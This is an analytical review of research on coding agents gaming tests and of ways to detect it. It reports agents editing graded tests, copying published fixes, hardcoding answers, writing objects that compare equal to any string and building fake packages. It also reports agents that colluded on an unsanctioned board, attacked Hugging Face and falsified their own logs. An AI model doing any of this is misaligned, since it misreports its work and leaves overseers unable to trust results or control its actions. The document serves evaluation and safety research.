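How much a log can prove depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that an agent sometimes does something dangerous, such as deleting a database. To say how often it does so, evaluators need labels that they have checked against human judgement, and to say that a behaviour causes passes or failures, they need an experiment. Published logs are also seldom a random sample, because developers chose to release them or someone had a reason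 to investigate the runs, so by themselves they are better evidence that something happens than of how often it does.

### A correct fix and an altered test

One such case comes from the benchmark SWE-bench-Live. *SWE-bench Goes Live* describes its tasks as drawn from GitHub issues created since 2024. The agent had to fix a bug in conan, a package manager for C and C++. According to agnitripathi, in *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests*, the fix was correct, but the agent also edited the unit test that would grade it, so that the test matched its code. The harness restored the project's version of the test, ran it, and recorded a clean pass.

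The harness was right about the program, but restoring the test also discarded the edit, so nothing in the result shows that the agent made one. Whether the agent altered a test and whether the program is wrong are separate questions, with four possible combinations:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Test left alone** | An ordinary pass | A masked failure if the visible tests miss the fault |
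| **Test altered** | The conan run | A masked failure if the edit hides the fault |

The edit may not have been misconduct either. If the old conan test required the faulty behaviour, any correct fix would have had to change the test. agnitripathi considers the edit circular because it made the test confirm the agent's assumption, but doesn't explain what the old test required.

In a post that also promoted a log-checking tool, agnitripathi examined only eight runs, all by the only agent on the benchmark whose published logs were readable. Four of the runs had passed, and in three of those the agent had edited test files.

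### Fixes that agents could look up

Another weakness of benchmarks built from old bugs is that the developers' fixes are often online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. An auditing agent read the logs of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the model had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history, which the benchmark had left in place. The model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful attempts.

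Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter harness, which replaced each project's history with a single snapshot until scoring and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
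| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Cursor has a commercial interest in how these models compare, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain acknowledges this and says Cursor doesn't regard the model's standard score there as reliable. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer fell from ninth of the 18 listed model settings to last. Jain also recommends benchmarks built from private code, and Cursor has one, CursorBench.

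The drop in score is much smaller than the amount of copying. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieved fixes, those passes covered about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. Even if the whole drop came from those tasks, the model could apparently solve about three quarters of them without the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a similar result. A leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub. Copying a fix therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't write one.

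Some of the drop may also be unrelated to copying, since blocking the network removes documentation that a developer would normally consult. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions. Jain reports that the model tried to find the answer more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

In Dan and colleagues' logs, the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) when the network was open. The models, tasks and set-ups differ from those behind the 57% figure, so neither figure is a general rate of looking up answers. The lower figure also casts some doubt on Jain's conclusion that the behaviour is far more common in newer models.

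With the network closed, a few agents that couldn't download a software package took another shortcut and made a fake version outside their patch. Their programs passed on their own machines but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patches to a clean copy. These were masked failures, because the patches depended on fake packages that existed only on the agents' machines.

### Tests as training rewards

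In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward is a passing test suite, a false green trains the model to repeat whatever produced it, and a false red trains it to avoid correct work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives an example of a false red. The task description said only "Code to delete a dataset", but the test required an exact output message that included a spelling mistake.

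The Qwen Team also automatically reviewed logs from Qwen-Turbo's training tasks for seven behaviours that might earn a pass without a real fix. The model passed 60.0% of all attempts.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code for the particular inputs or names in the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
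| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes test settings or the environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| External fix lookup | Searches the web for details of the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains or applies the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

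Only the two behaviours that involve finding a published fix correlated with a higher pass rate. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. It takes the low pass rates for the other five behaviours as a sign that such precautions help. Another possible reason is that agents tamper when they are stuck on tasks they would have failed anyway. The correlations are weak, ranging from −0.11 to 0.05.

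The labels also cover some ordinary work. In the example of test-oracle tampering, an agent working on Django decided to leave the existing tests alone and wrote a new test file to reproduce the bug, as many developers would. The Qwen Team is concerned that such a file could affect the grading if it stayed in the project. That is a reason to remove the file, but it is hardly evidence of cheating. The 3.7% therefore does not measure how often agents falsified tests.

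The Qwen Team added a monitor to training to discourage shortcuts. It checked each log against a list of known signs of looking up an answer and reduced the reward when it found any. Between rounds, another agent read a selection of logs for new shortcuts to add to the list. The first two rows below give average results on three versions of SWE-bench, and the third is the sum of the first two.

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
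|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| **All passes** | **68.8%** | **61.1%** |

An evaluator who compared only total pass rates would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. Towards the end of that model's training, the share of passes with no flagged shortcut fell sharply, while the total pass rate could stay high.

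The 0.6% is less certain than the rise in unflagged passes, because the monitor used in training also produced that figure. The model may have learned to avoid the shortcuts on the list while still using others. A program can also be wrong despite an unflagged pass, since the monitor checks how the agent worked and not whether the tests were strong enough. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers must keep revising the tests and the monitor. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a similar experience. Cursor deleted features from working projects, had the model rebuild them with the tests as the reward, and found that training on many such artificial tasks could lead to unexpected reward hacking.

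### Tests that agents add to real projects

Code that agents submit to public projects is another record of their work. It usually comes without a log or a held-out suite, but later developers will rely on any tests it includes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that 49.6% of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed a program's code also changed its tests. For the rest, a passing suite shows only that the older tests still pass.

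The 86,156 test-file changes that Banik and colleagues classified in June 2026 came from 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects, all with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. OpenAI Codex had written 65% of the pull requests. Banik and colleagues sorted the changes by the checks in the added lines. Five categories, which together make up the 80.2%, count as weak:

- no assertion at all
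- only a check that something exists
- only a true-or-false assertion
- only a check that the program called a stand-in for another component
- only a comparison with a stored snapshot of earlier output

The strong categories are comparisons with an expected value (11.3%), checks of errors, types or contents (about 2.8%), and combinations of these (5.7%). Two of the researchers labeled 384 of the changes by hand, and the automatic classifier assigned the same category to 86.7% of them. Strong checks were somewhat more common when the agent was fixing a bug (25.6%) than when it was adding a feature (18.2%).

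Banik and colleagues' study has no human comparison. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Among the test methods that agents had helped to add, 6.4% had no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% of those in pull requests without detectable agent involvement. The 10.6% may be somewhat inflated, because people more often put their assertions in separate helper functions, which the count leaves out. The 6.4% doesn't contradict Banik and colleagues' 80.2%, because they looked at changed lines and required a strong assertion, while Milanese and colleagues looked at whole test methods and accepted any assertion.

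Milanese and colleagues also counted existing tests that lost their only checks, the clearest sign that someone had weakened them. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in human pull requests. They conclude that their data don't settle whether agents weaken tests more often. A few projects account for much of the difference, and it is reversed in a model of the typical project. Some of the missing checks may also have moved into helper functions.

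Neither study shows how many of the programs were wrong.

### When agents reach the held-out material

Once an agent can access the hidden tests, passing them is no better evidence that its code works on other inputs than passing the visible tests. In Cursor's logs, one agent found a web page that exposed a task's hidden tests and reference solution. Another obtained the hidden test files and copied the expected error message into its code.

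The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answer key, so hiding the answers would not have removed the incentive.

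The investigators relied largely on the agents' logs, and the agents had tampered with some of them too. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. The sample included only agents that had used the message board, so the 7% is weak evidence about agents in general. Still, an evaluator can't assume a log is accurate if the agent could alter it.

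## Experiments that compare ways of detecting gamed tests

People can't read the log of every run, so evaluators rely on automatic detectors. These detectors run held-out tests, check whether the agent changed the test files, or ask a language model to judge the agent's work. To find out how often a detector is wrong, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the agent gamed the tests. To get such runs, some researchers review runs by hand, some build tasks that an agent can pass only by breaking the rules, and some write the runs themselves.

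### Three detectors on the same programs

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld released *EvilGenie* in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. For each problem, the agent gets a folder with the problem statement, a file for its solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs them. The agent has ten minutes and can edit all four files. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests, without telling the agents.

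They tried three commercial agents with 2025 models: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three detectors then examined each result:

- **Held-out tests** flagged any program that passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test.
- **An edit check** flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.
- **Model judges** read the problem and the final program, and classed the program as a reward hack, a heuristic solution or an honest attempt.

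A heuristic solution works on many inputs without solving the problem in general. One of Claude's programs tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones. *EvilGenie* treats such solutions as undesirable but not as reward hacking, because they may be the best the agent could do.

The tests agree with the problem statement on 145 of the problems. The table converts the published percentages for Claude on those problems into numbers of programs.

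| Final label | Passed everything | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 24 |

The held-out tests flagged the six programs in the middle column. Four were hacks or heuristic solutions, and two were honest attempts that ran too slowly. Three other heuristic solutions passed everything because the problem's test cases were badly distributed. The held-out tests therefore caught four of the seven hacks and heuristic solutions that passed the visible suite, or four of 33 if those that failed a visible test are included.

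Which figure matters depends on the evaluator's goal. Someone who wants working programs can ignore the last column, because those programs failed the visible tests. For that evaluator, the two slow programs count as masked failures, and flagging them is a false alarm only when the goal is to detect gaming. Someone studying how agents behave needs to find the other 26 hacks and heuristic solutions, which held-out tests don't help with.

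The edit check did worse. On the clear problems it flagged six runs, all by Gemini, and the submitted program was correct in all six. In five, Gemini had deleted the test files after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the test script, treating the script's handling of input and output as wrong, and the edit removed the time limit. The researchers count that edit as reward hacking, although the program, like the one in the conan run, passes the original tests.

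### The judges' record

On the clear problems, the model judges GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. GPT-5 caught every hack but raised one false alarm, over a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed every hack.

However, there were very few hacks to find. *EvilGenie* reports 12 true cases, though the judges' results add up to 11, and only four of those were on clear problems. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time, so the perfect scores are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 50%.

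The human review also depended on the detectors. People reviewed 27 problems in total, mostly because a detector had flagged a program, and spot-checked some of the rest. If every detector missed a hack, it was probably labeled an honest attempt. Claude alone had 30 heuristic solutions on the clear problems, more than the number of problems reviewed, so a model must have assigned some of those labels without human confirmation.

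### Attempts that fail

Two of Claude's three hacks on clear problems failed the visible tests. Claude had stored the answers to only some of the test cases, and in many such runs it then returned to looking for a real solution. A study that examines only passing programs would miss these attempts.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a monitor learns only from successful hacks. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, worked on contest problems. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs, and human reviewers who checked 305 runs agreed with 97% of the labels. The researchers then trained one kind of monitor to recognise any attempted hack and another to recognise only hacks that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

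To compare the monitors, the researchers took pairs of runs on the same problem, one with a shortcut and one without, and checked which run each monitor rated as more suspicious. Where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on attempts picked the run with the shortcut 96% to nearly 100% of the time. Monitors trained on successes picked it only 13% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These monitors recognised successful hacks well but had learned to rate failed attempts as innocent.

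The data also include 150 runs in which the agent couldn't edit the tests, took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests. An evaluator who looked for a gap between visible and hidden test results would miss all of them. Qwen3-8B is far weaker than a commercial coding agent, so the study provides little evidence about how often current agents try such shortcuts.

### When the visible tests are wrong or arbitrary

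The remaining nine problems in *EvilGenie* have tests that reject correct answers or contradict the problem statement. One of them gives a number N and asks for two numbers A and M such that N is the smallest n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. When N is 1 and M is 1, any allowed A works, but the test accepts only 20250126. An agent can't work out that number, so it can pass only by copying the answer from the test file or changing the test.

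Agents stored the expected answers far more often on these problems:

| Agent | Hardcoded answers, clear problems | Hardcoded answers, faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 of 145 (0.7%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 of 145 (2.1%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0 of 145 | 2 of 9 (22%) |

Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the increase for Codex is far too large to be due to chance. The increase suggests that how often an agent games tests depends heavily on their quality, and that a benchmark with many bad tests will make its agents look less honest.

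Hardcoding did not always make the program worse. An agent that stores 20250126 gives a correct answer for that input, although it did not work the answer out itself. In another problem, the answer key was wrong. For the input 27, the key gave "3 0", although the problem asked for positive integers and one of its examples contradicted the key. GPT-5 added special logic to produce the answers the tests required. The resulting program violates the specification but passes the visible tests because they contain the same error.

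Most of the model judges missed this case because they saw the program but not the tests, so the special logic looked like an honest mistake. As a judge, GPT-5 made four errors on the nine faulty problems (two false positives and two false negatives) and one on the 145 clear ones. The researchers think nearly all of its classifications on the faulty problems were defensible. This is fair, since people could reasonably disagree about whether matching an arbitrary key is cheating.

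### Tests that contradict the specification on purpose

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such conflicts deliberately. They changed the tests of existing tasks so that no program could both follow the specification and pass. In the leap-year example, a "one-off" change would turn the correct assertion about 1900 into a wrong one:

```python
assert is_leap(1900) == False   # original
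assert is_leap(1900) == True    # one-off change
```

A "conflicting" change would keep both lines, and no ordinary function can satisfy both. If an agent passes either version, the evaluator knows without any judge that the agent violated the specification or altered the tests. Zhong and colleagues call the share of these tasks that an agent passes its "cheating rate."

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept a change only if the unrepaired code and the gold patch both failed the new tests, which left 349 tasks of each type. They couldn't check the 103 LiveCodeBench problems this way because they had no reference solutions for them. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers instructed them not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test contradicted the specification.

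| Model | Cheating rate on one-off SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Within SWE-bench, however, agents cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even shortcuts take longer to find in tasks that require a deep understanding of the code.

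Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one conflicting task from Django, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a new class whose comparison method returned true for any string. In another conflicting task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function returned a different answer on its second call.

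### Instructions, access and a way to stop

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated on the contest problems. When the prompt said only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification. A stricter prompt told them to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. With that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The four prompts that Zhong and colleagues tried did not significantly change performance on the original problems.

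The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks was 54% with the strict instructions and 66% with looser ones, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 50% and 55%. Letting agents end a run by reporting a faulty task to a human helped GPT-5 and o3 more, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access preserved most of their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still write special cases for the tests they saw. Allowing several submissions with repeated feedback raised the average pass rate across all models on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

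All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives more recent figures for a different set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0%, or 37.5% when discouraged.

### What an artificial conflict can show

The method's main advantage is that the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Its main limit is that it measures how agents respond to a contradiction, not how often they game valid tests. OpenAI's audits found contradictions in real benchmarks, but an agent that cheats on three quarters of contradictory tasks may rarely cheat on ordinary ones.

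A pass can also come from a correct program. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a task from scikit-learn in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 first fixed the reported bug correctly. It then ran the altered tests and found an assertion that two references to the same class should be different objects. It checked in Python that this was impossible, reversed the assertion, and said so in its final summary. The edit broke an explicit instruction to leave the tests alone, and counts towards the cheating rate. The program would presumably pass the original test.

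*EvilGenie* similarly objects that a user would arguably want a faulty test corrected. That seems right when the agent reports the edit, but much less so when it disguises the edit with a class whose instances equal every string. The overall rate combines the two cases, so an evaluator interested in masked failures would have to run the programs against the original tests and count the failures separately.

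Rates on ordinary tasks can also change sharply between models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models review 3,810 passing runs for deliberate exploits. On SWE-bench Pro, they found at least one exploit in 73% of the tasks compared for Claude Fable 5 and in 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The rate was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these exploits involved finding the reference solution in the project's history. Because the set-ups differed, the figures are more useful for describing these runs than for ranking the models, but they are a good reason not to apply ImpossibleBench's 2025 rates to current agents.

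### Judges on longer and subtler runs

ImpossibleBench can also test judges, because every pass on an impossible task is a known violation. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the logs of such passes and told them to answer "cheating" whenever they were unsure. The two judges caught 86% to 89% of the violations on contest problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

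Some agents gave reasons that the judges accepted. One Django task was to stop using two outdated option names. The altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct order, then reversed it when the test failed, citing backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4 judged this legitimate, since the program still supported both names.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave the judge a still harder task in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of conversations between a user and a coding agent, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. The conversations average 26 messages each. The hacks cover 54 categories, including altered tests, longer time limits and excessive comments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the records, with instructions to make the hacks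 subtle and the honest runs hard to recognise as honest. Three software engineers then reviewed the records and rejected about a fifth.

GPT-5.2 was the best judge, with a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it compared several. The paper describes the higher figure as the share of hacks detected, but defines the rate as a macro F1 score. An F1 score combines the share of hacks that the judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and the macro version averages the score for hacks with the equivalent score for honest runs. On the full set of 517, a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% by catching one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about a third. Claude Opus 4.5 performed roughly like this when it read single records, raising no false alarms but missing most of the hacks.

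Every model did better when it could compare records. Deshpande and colleagues showed the judges groups of five or ten records, of which 25%, 50% or 90% were honest. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 points with groups of ten. Judges were better at naming the type of hack when most of the group was honest, plausibly because honest runs show what normal work looks like. The set-up may exaggerate the benefit, though, because every group of ten contained at least one hack, while many groups in practice would contain none.

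### Why one judge looks excellent and another poor

Judges were nearly perfect in *EvilGenie* and weak in TRACE, but these results are compatible because the two benchmarks set very different tasks. An *EvilGenie* judge reads one short program, with a prompt that lists the tricks to look for. The hack may be a line that opens the file of test cases, or a table of stored outputs. TRACE's judges read a long conversation without the list of categories, and the hack might be a decision that the user had approved. They often cleared such runs on the grounds that the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about it.

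TRACE and EvilGenie also differ in the types of hack they contain. When TRACE's judges detected a hack, they were fairly good at identifying altered tests and code aimed at particular test cases, which are the main types in EvilGenie. They were much worse at identifying misuse of tools and leaked information. ImpossibleBench provides the most direct evidence that the coding task affects detection, because the same judges, with the same prompt, did far worse on large projects than on contest problems.

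Adding a second judge may not help much. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, reports that its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labeled a small set chosen mainly for its difficulty, and each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases (76%). When the judges agreed with each other, they matched it in 18 of 23 (78%), barely more often than either judge alone.

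Human labels are not always a firm standard either. Two researchers on Luo and colleagues' study independently labeled 39 passing runs as legitimate, undeserved, or undeserved because of deliberate exploitation. They agreed on 31, and the same person was stricter in all eight disagreements. The model judges matched all 31 agreed labels, but the other eight runs, which were probably the hardest, had no agreed label to check the judges against.

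## Checking the checker by planting faults and running controls

Researchers could measure those detectors because they already knew which runs contained a hack. An evaluator can measure a test suite in a similar way, by planting a known fault in a correct program and checking whether any test fails. This is called mutation testing, and SWE-ABS used it to strengthen its suites. The faulty program is called a mutant, and it survives if it passes every test.

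The full leap-year rule is enough to show how it works:

```python
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

| Planted change | Four visible tests | Six held-out tests | Year that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything after `year % 4 == 0` | green | red | 1900 |
| Change 400 to 200 | green | green | 2200 |
| Change 100 to 25 | green | green | none |

The second mutant survives even the held-out tests with the correct key, because none of them uses a year divisible by 200 but not by 400. Adding 2200 would expose it. No test can expose the third, since a multiple of 4 is divisible by 25 exactly when it is divisible by 100. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and they must exclude such mutants before using the share caught as the suite's score.

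### Ten planted faults in a chat program

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, tested checks for the code that rebuilds the visible conversation in a chat interface for agents. The code works from events that may arrive twice, late or in the wrong order. They wrote a correct version, a version with six kinds of mistake, and eleven checks. The correct version passed all eleven checks and the faulty one failed eight, which is the usual evidence that a suite works.

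Xu and Tao then removed one safeguard, the code that ignores events it has already processed, from the correct version. This mutant passed all eleven checks, including two meant to test repeated events. One reason was a second safeguard, which rejected any event whose sequence number was not newer than the last. The repeated events in the tests all had sequence numbers, so the second safeguard stopped them. They added a twelfth check, which repeats an event without a sequence number.

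Next, Xu and Tao froze the suite and had a reader who had designed none of its inputs specify ten new faults. The twelve checks caught five. To find out why the checks missed the other five, they ran each mutant alongside the correct program and compared the two after every step.

| Surviving fault | Internal state | Visible output | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores capital letters when comparing session names | same | same | Two sessions whose names differ only in capitals |
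| Lets an update with an equal version number undo a finished status | same | same | An update with an equal version number |
| Lets an acknowledgment overwrite a more detailed status | same | same | An acknowledgment that arrives after the event it confirms |
| Ignores repeats of message events only | different | same | A repeated event of another type |
| Remembers only the last event | different | same | A repeat that arrives after another event |

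In the first three cases, the altered code ran but computed the same result as the original. The program's state stayed correct, so these cases need new inputs. In the last two, the fault corrupted the program's record of past events, but no test later repeated an event that was missing from the record. Either a new input or an assertion that inspected the record would catch both.

Xu and Tao chose new inputs for all five faults and reused the existing assertions, so any improvement had to come from the inputs. They recorded in advance which input should expose which fault, and all five predictions were right. The enlarged suite caught all ten faults, and the correct program still passed.

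The ten out of ten doesn't predict how the suite would do on new faults, because Xu and Tao designed the inputs after studying these survivors. The five out of ten is a fairer test, but the reader was trying to get faults past the checks, so it isn't a detection rate for ordinary bugs either. The program was also artificial. The method of comparing states seems likely to carry over to other programs, since a pass or fail doesn't show whether a tester needs to write an assertion or an input. It takes one run of the suite per mutant, requires recording the program's state, and needs a version known to be correct.

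### Planting faults in the grader

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted faults in the oracle of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that includes the airline tasks. The oracle checks whether the agent left the database in the right state and whether its replies contain any required text. It determines the right state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution.

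Chen wrote eight checks. Five are rules that should hold for any task:

- Scoring must not change the database.
- Scoring the same run twice must give the same verdict.
- The order in which runs are scored must not matter.
- An error during scoring must be reported and must leave the database as it was.
- After a run ends, the database must still hold what the agent left there.

The other three use known answers. The reference solution must pass, an accepted alternative spelling must pass, and an agent that does nothing or only says the right words must fail.

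Chen wrote 21 faulty oracles covering seven classes of defect, such as always passing or ignoring the database. Each was tried in three settings, two from τ-bench and one artificial, for a total of 63 cases. In 57 of these, a separate probe confirmed that the faulty oracle behaved differently from the sound one. The checks detected 54 of those 57 (95%), or 56 of all 63 (89%) if the six unconfirmed cases are included.

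The checks missed the same defect in all three settings. The defective oracle hid its own errors, so the check for errors recorded "not applicable". A summary by class would not show this miss, because the checks detected at least one defect of every class in every setting. Chen wrote all the defects, so neither percentage is a detection rate for unknown defects.

The real defect was in τ-bench's scoring function, which never restores the database after running the reference solution. The first verdict is still correct, and the benchmark's software uses only that one. But Chen's harness scored each run again after it had ended, when the database held the reference solution's results, so an agent that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check. Chen had found this defect in an earlier study and reintroduced it to confirm that the checks detect it.

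Chen corrected the scores by repeating the recorded actions of all 4,320 runs on a clean database. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, although its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful.

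Scoring a finished run twice would have exposed the defect with very little work, and without a model, a reference solution or a person. The full set of checks is harder to reuse. Chen could not apply it to a second benchmark because outside software could not reconstruct the correct final state.

### A procedure for a green suite and a red check

Often an evaluator already has a program that passes its visible tests and fails the separate check, and needs to know why. The following controls run from cheap and mechanical to slow and open to argument:

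1. Restore the original tests and rerun them in a fresh environment. This removes anything that the author's edits or machine contributed.
2. Run the reference solution, which must pass. If it fails, the check can't recognise a correct program.
3. Run an empty submission, which leaves the starting code unchanged and must fail. If it passes, the check doesn't require the work.
4. Repeat these runs to find tests whose results vary by chance.
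5. Run a second correct solution with a different design. This exposes tests that accept only the reference solution's approach.
6. Compare each failing assertion with the specification, because the reference solution and the answer key may share a mistake.
7. Only then read the program and the agent's log.

Someone who starts with the code can usually find something odd in it, and may blame that for a failure the environment caused. When Dong and colleagues reviewed recorded failures, they first decided whether the agent, the checker or the task was at fault, and diagnosed the agent's behaviour only if the agent was at fault.

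### Fresh reruns and repeats

The case for rerunning tests from an untouched copy is strong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The exploit worked because the tests ran in a container that the agent or its patch could modify.

Reruns are also cheap. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, took 1,929 recorded results on SWE-bench Verified and ran each patch six times in fresh containers. The 11,574 runs took 69 container-hours, or about 21 seconds each. In 23 cases all six reruns contradicted the recorded verdict:

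- Seven followed a change to the list of required tests.
- Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach.
- Seven had no known cause, and disappeared on a second machine.

A fresh result may therefore be wrong. In the nine web cases, cutting off the network as a precaution caused the disagreement. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) warns that a valid patch can also fail if it changes what the software needs and the evaluator's environment still matches the old code.

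Only two of the 1,929 results varied across the three runs with normal processing power, but three runs can miss intermittent failures. A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same result in all three runs. An evaluator would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for runs where the tests can't be shown to have run on the right program. It also advises evaluators to record every attempt. Evaluators who rerun a failing check until it passes and keep only the last result will accept programs that passed by luck.

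### What the reference and the empty submission can miss

Some benchmark makers already require the reference control. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) includes a task only if its reference solution runs reproducibly and gets full marks on every hidden case. Ding and colleagues ran both controls three times on 120 SWE-bench Pro tasks with the network off, and 113 tasks behaved as expected. On two of the others the reference failed in every set-up, on one it failed because it needed a download, and on four the tests ran out of memory. A failed test on any of those seven tasks would not have been evidence that the program was wrong.

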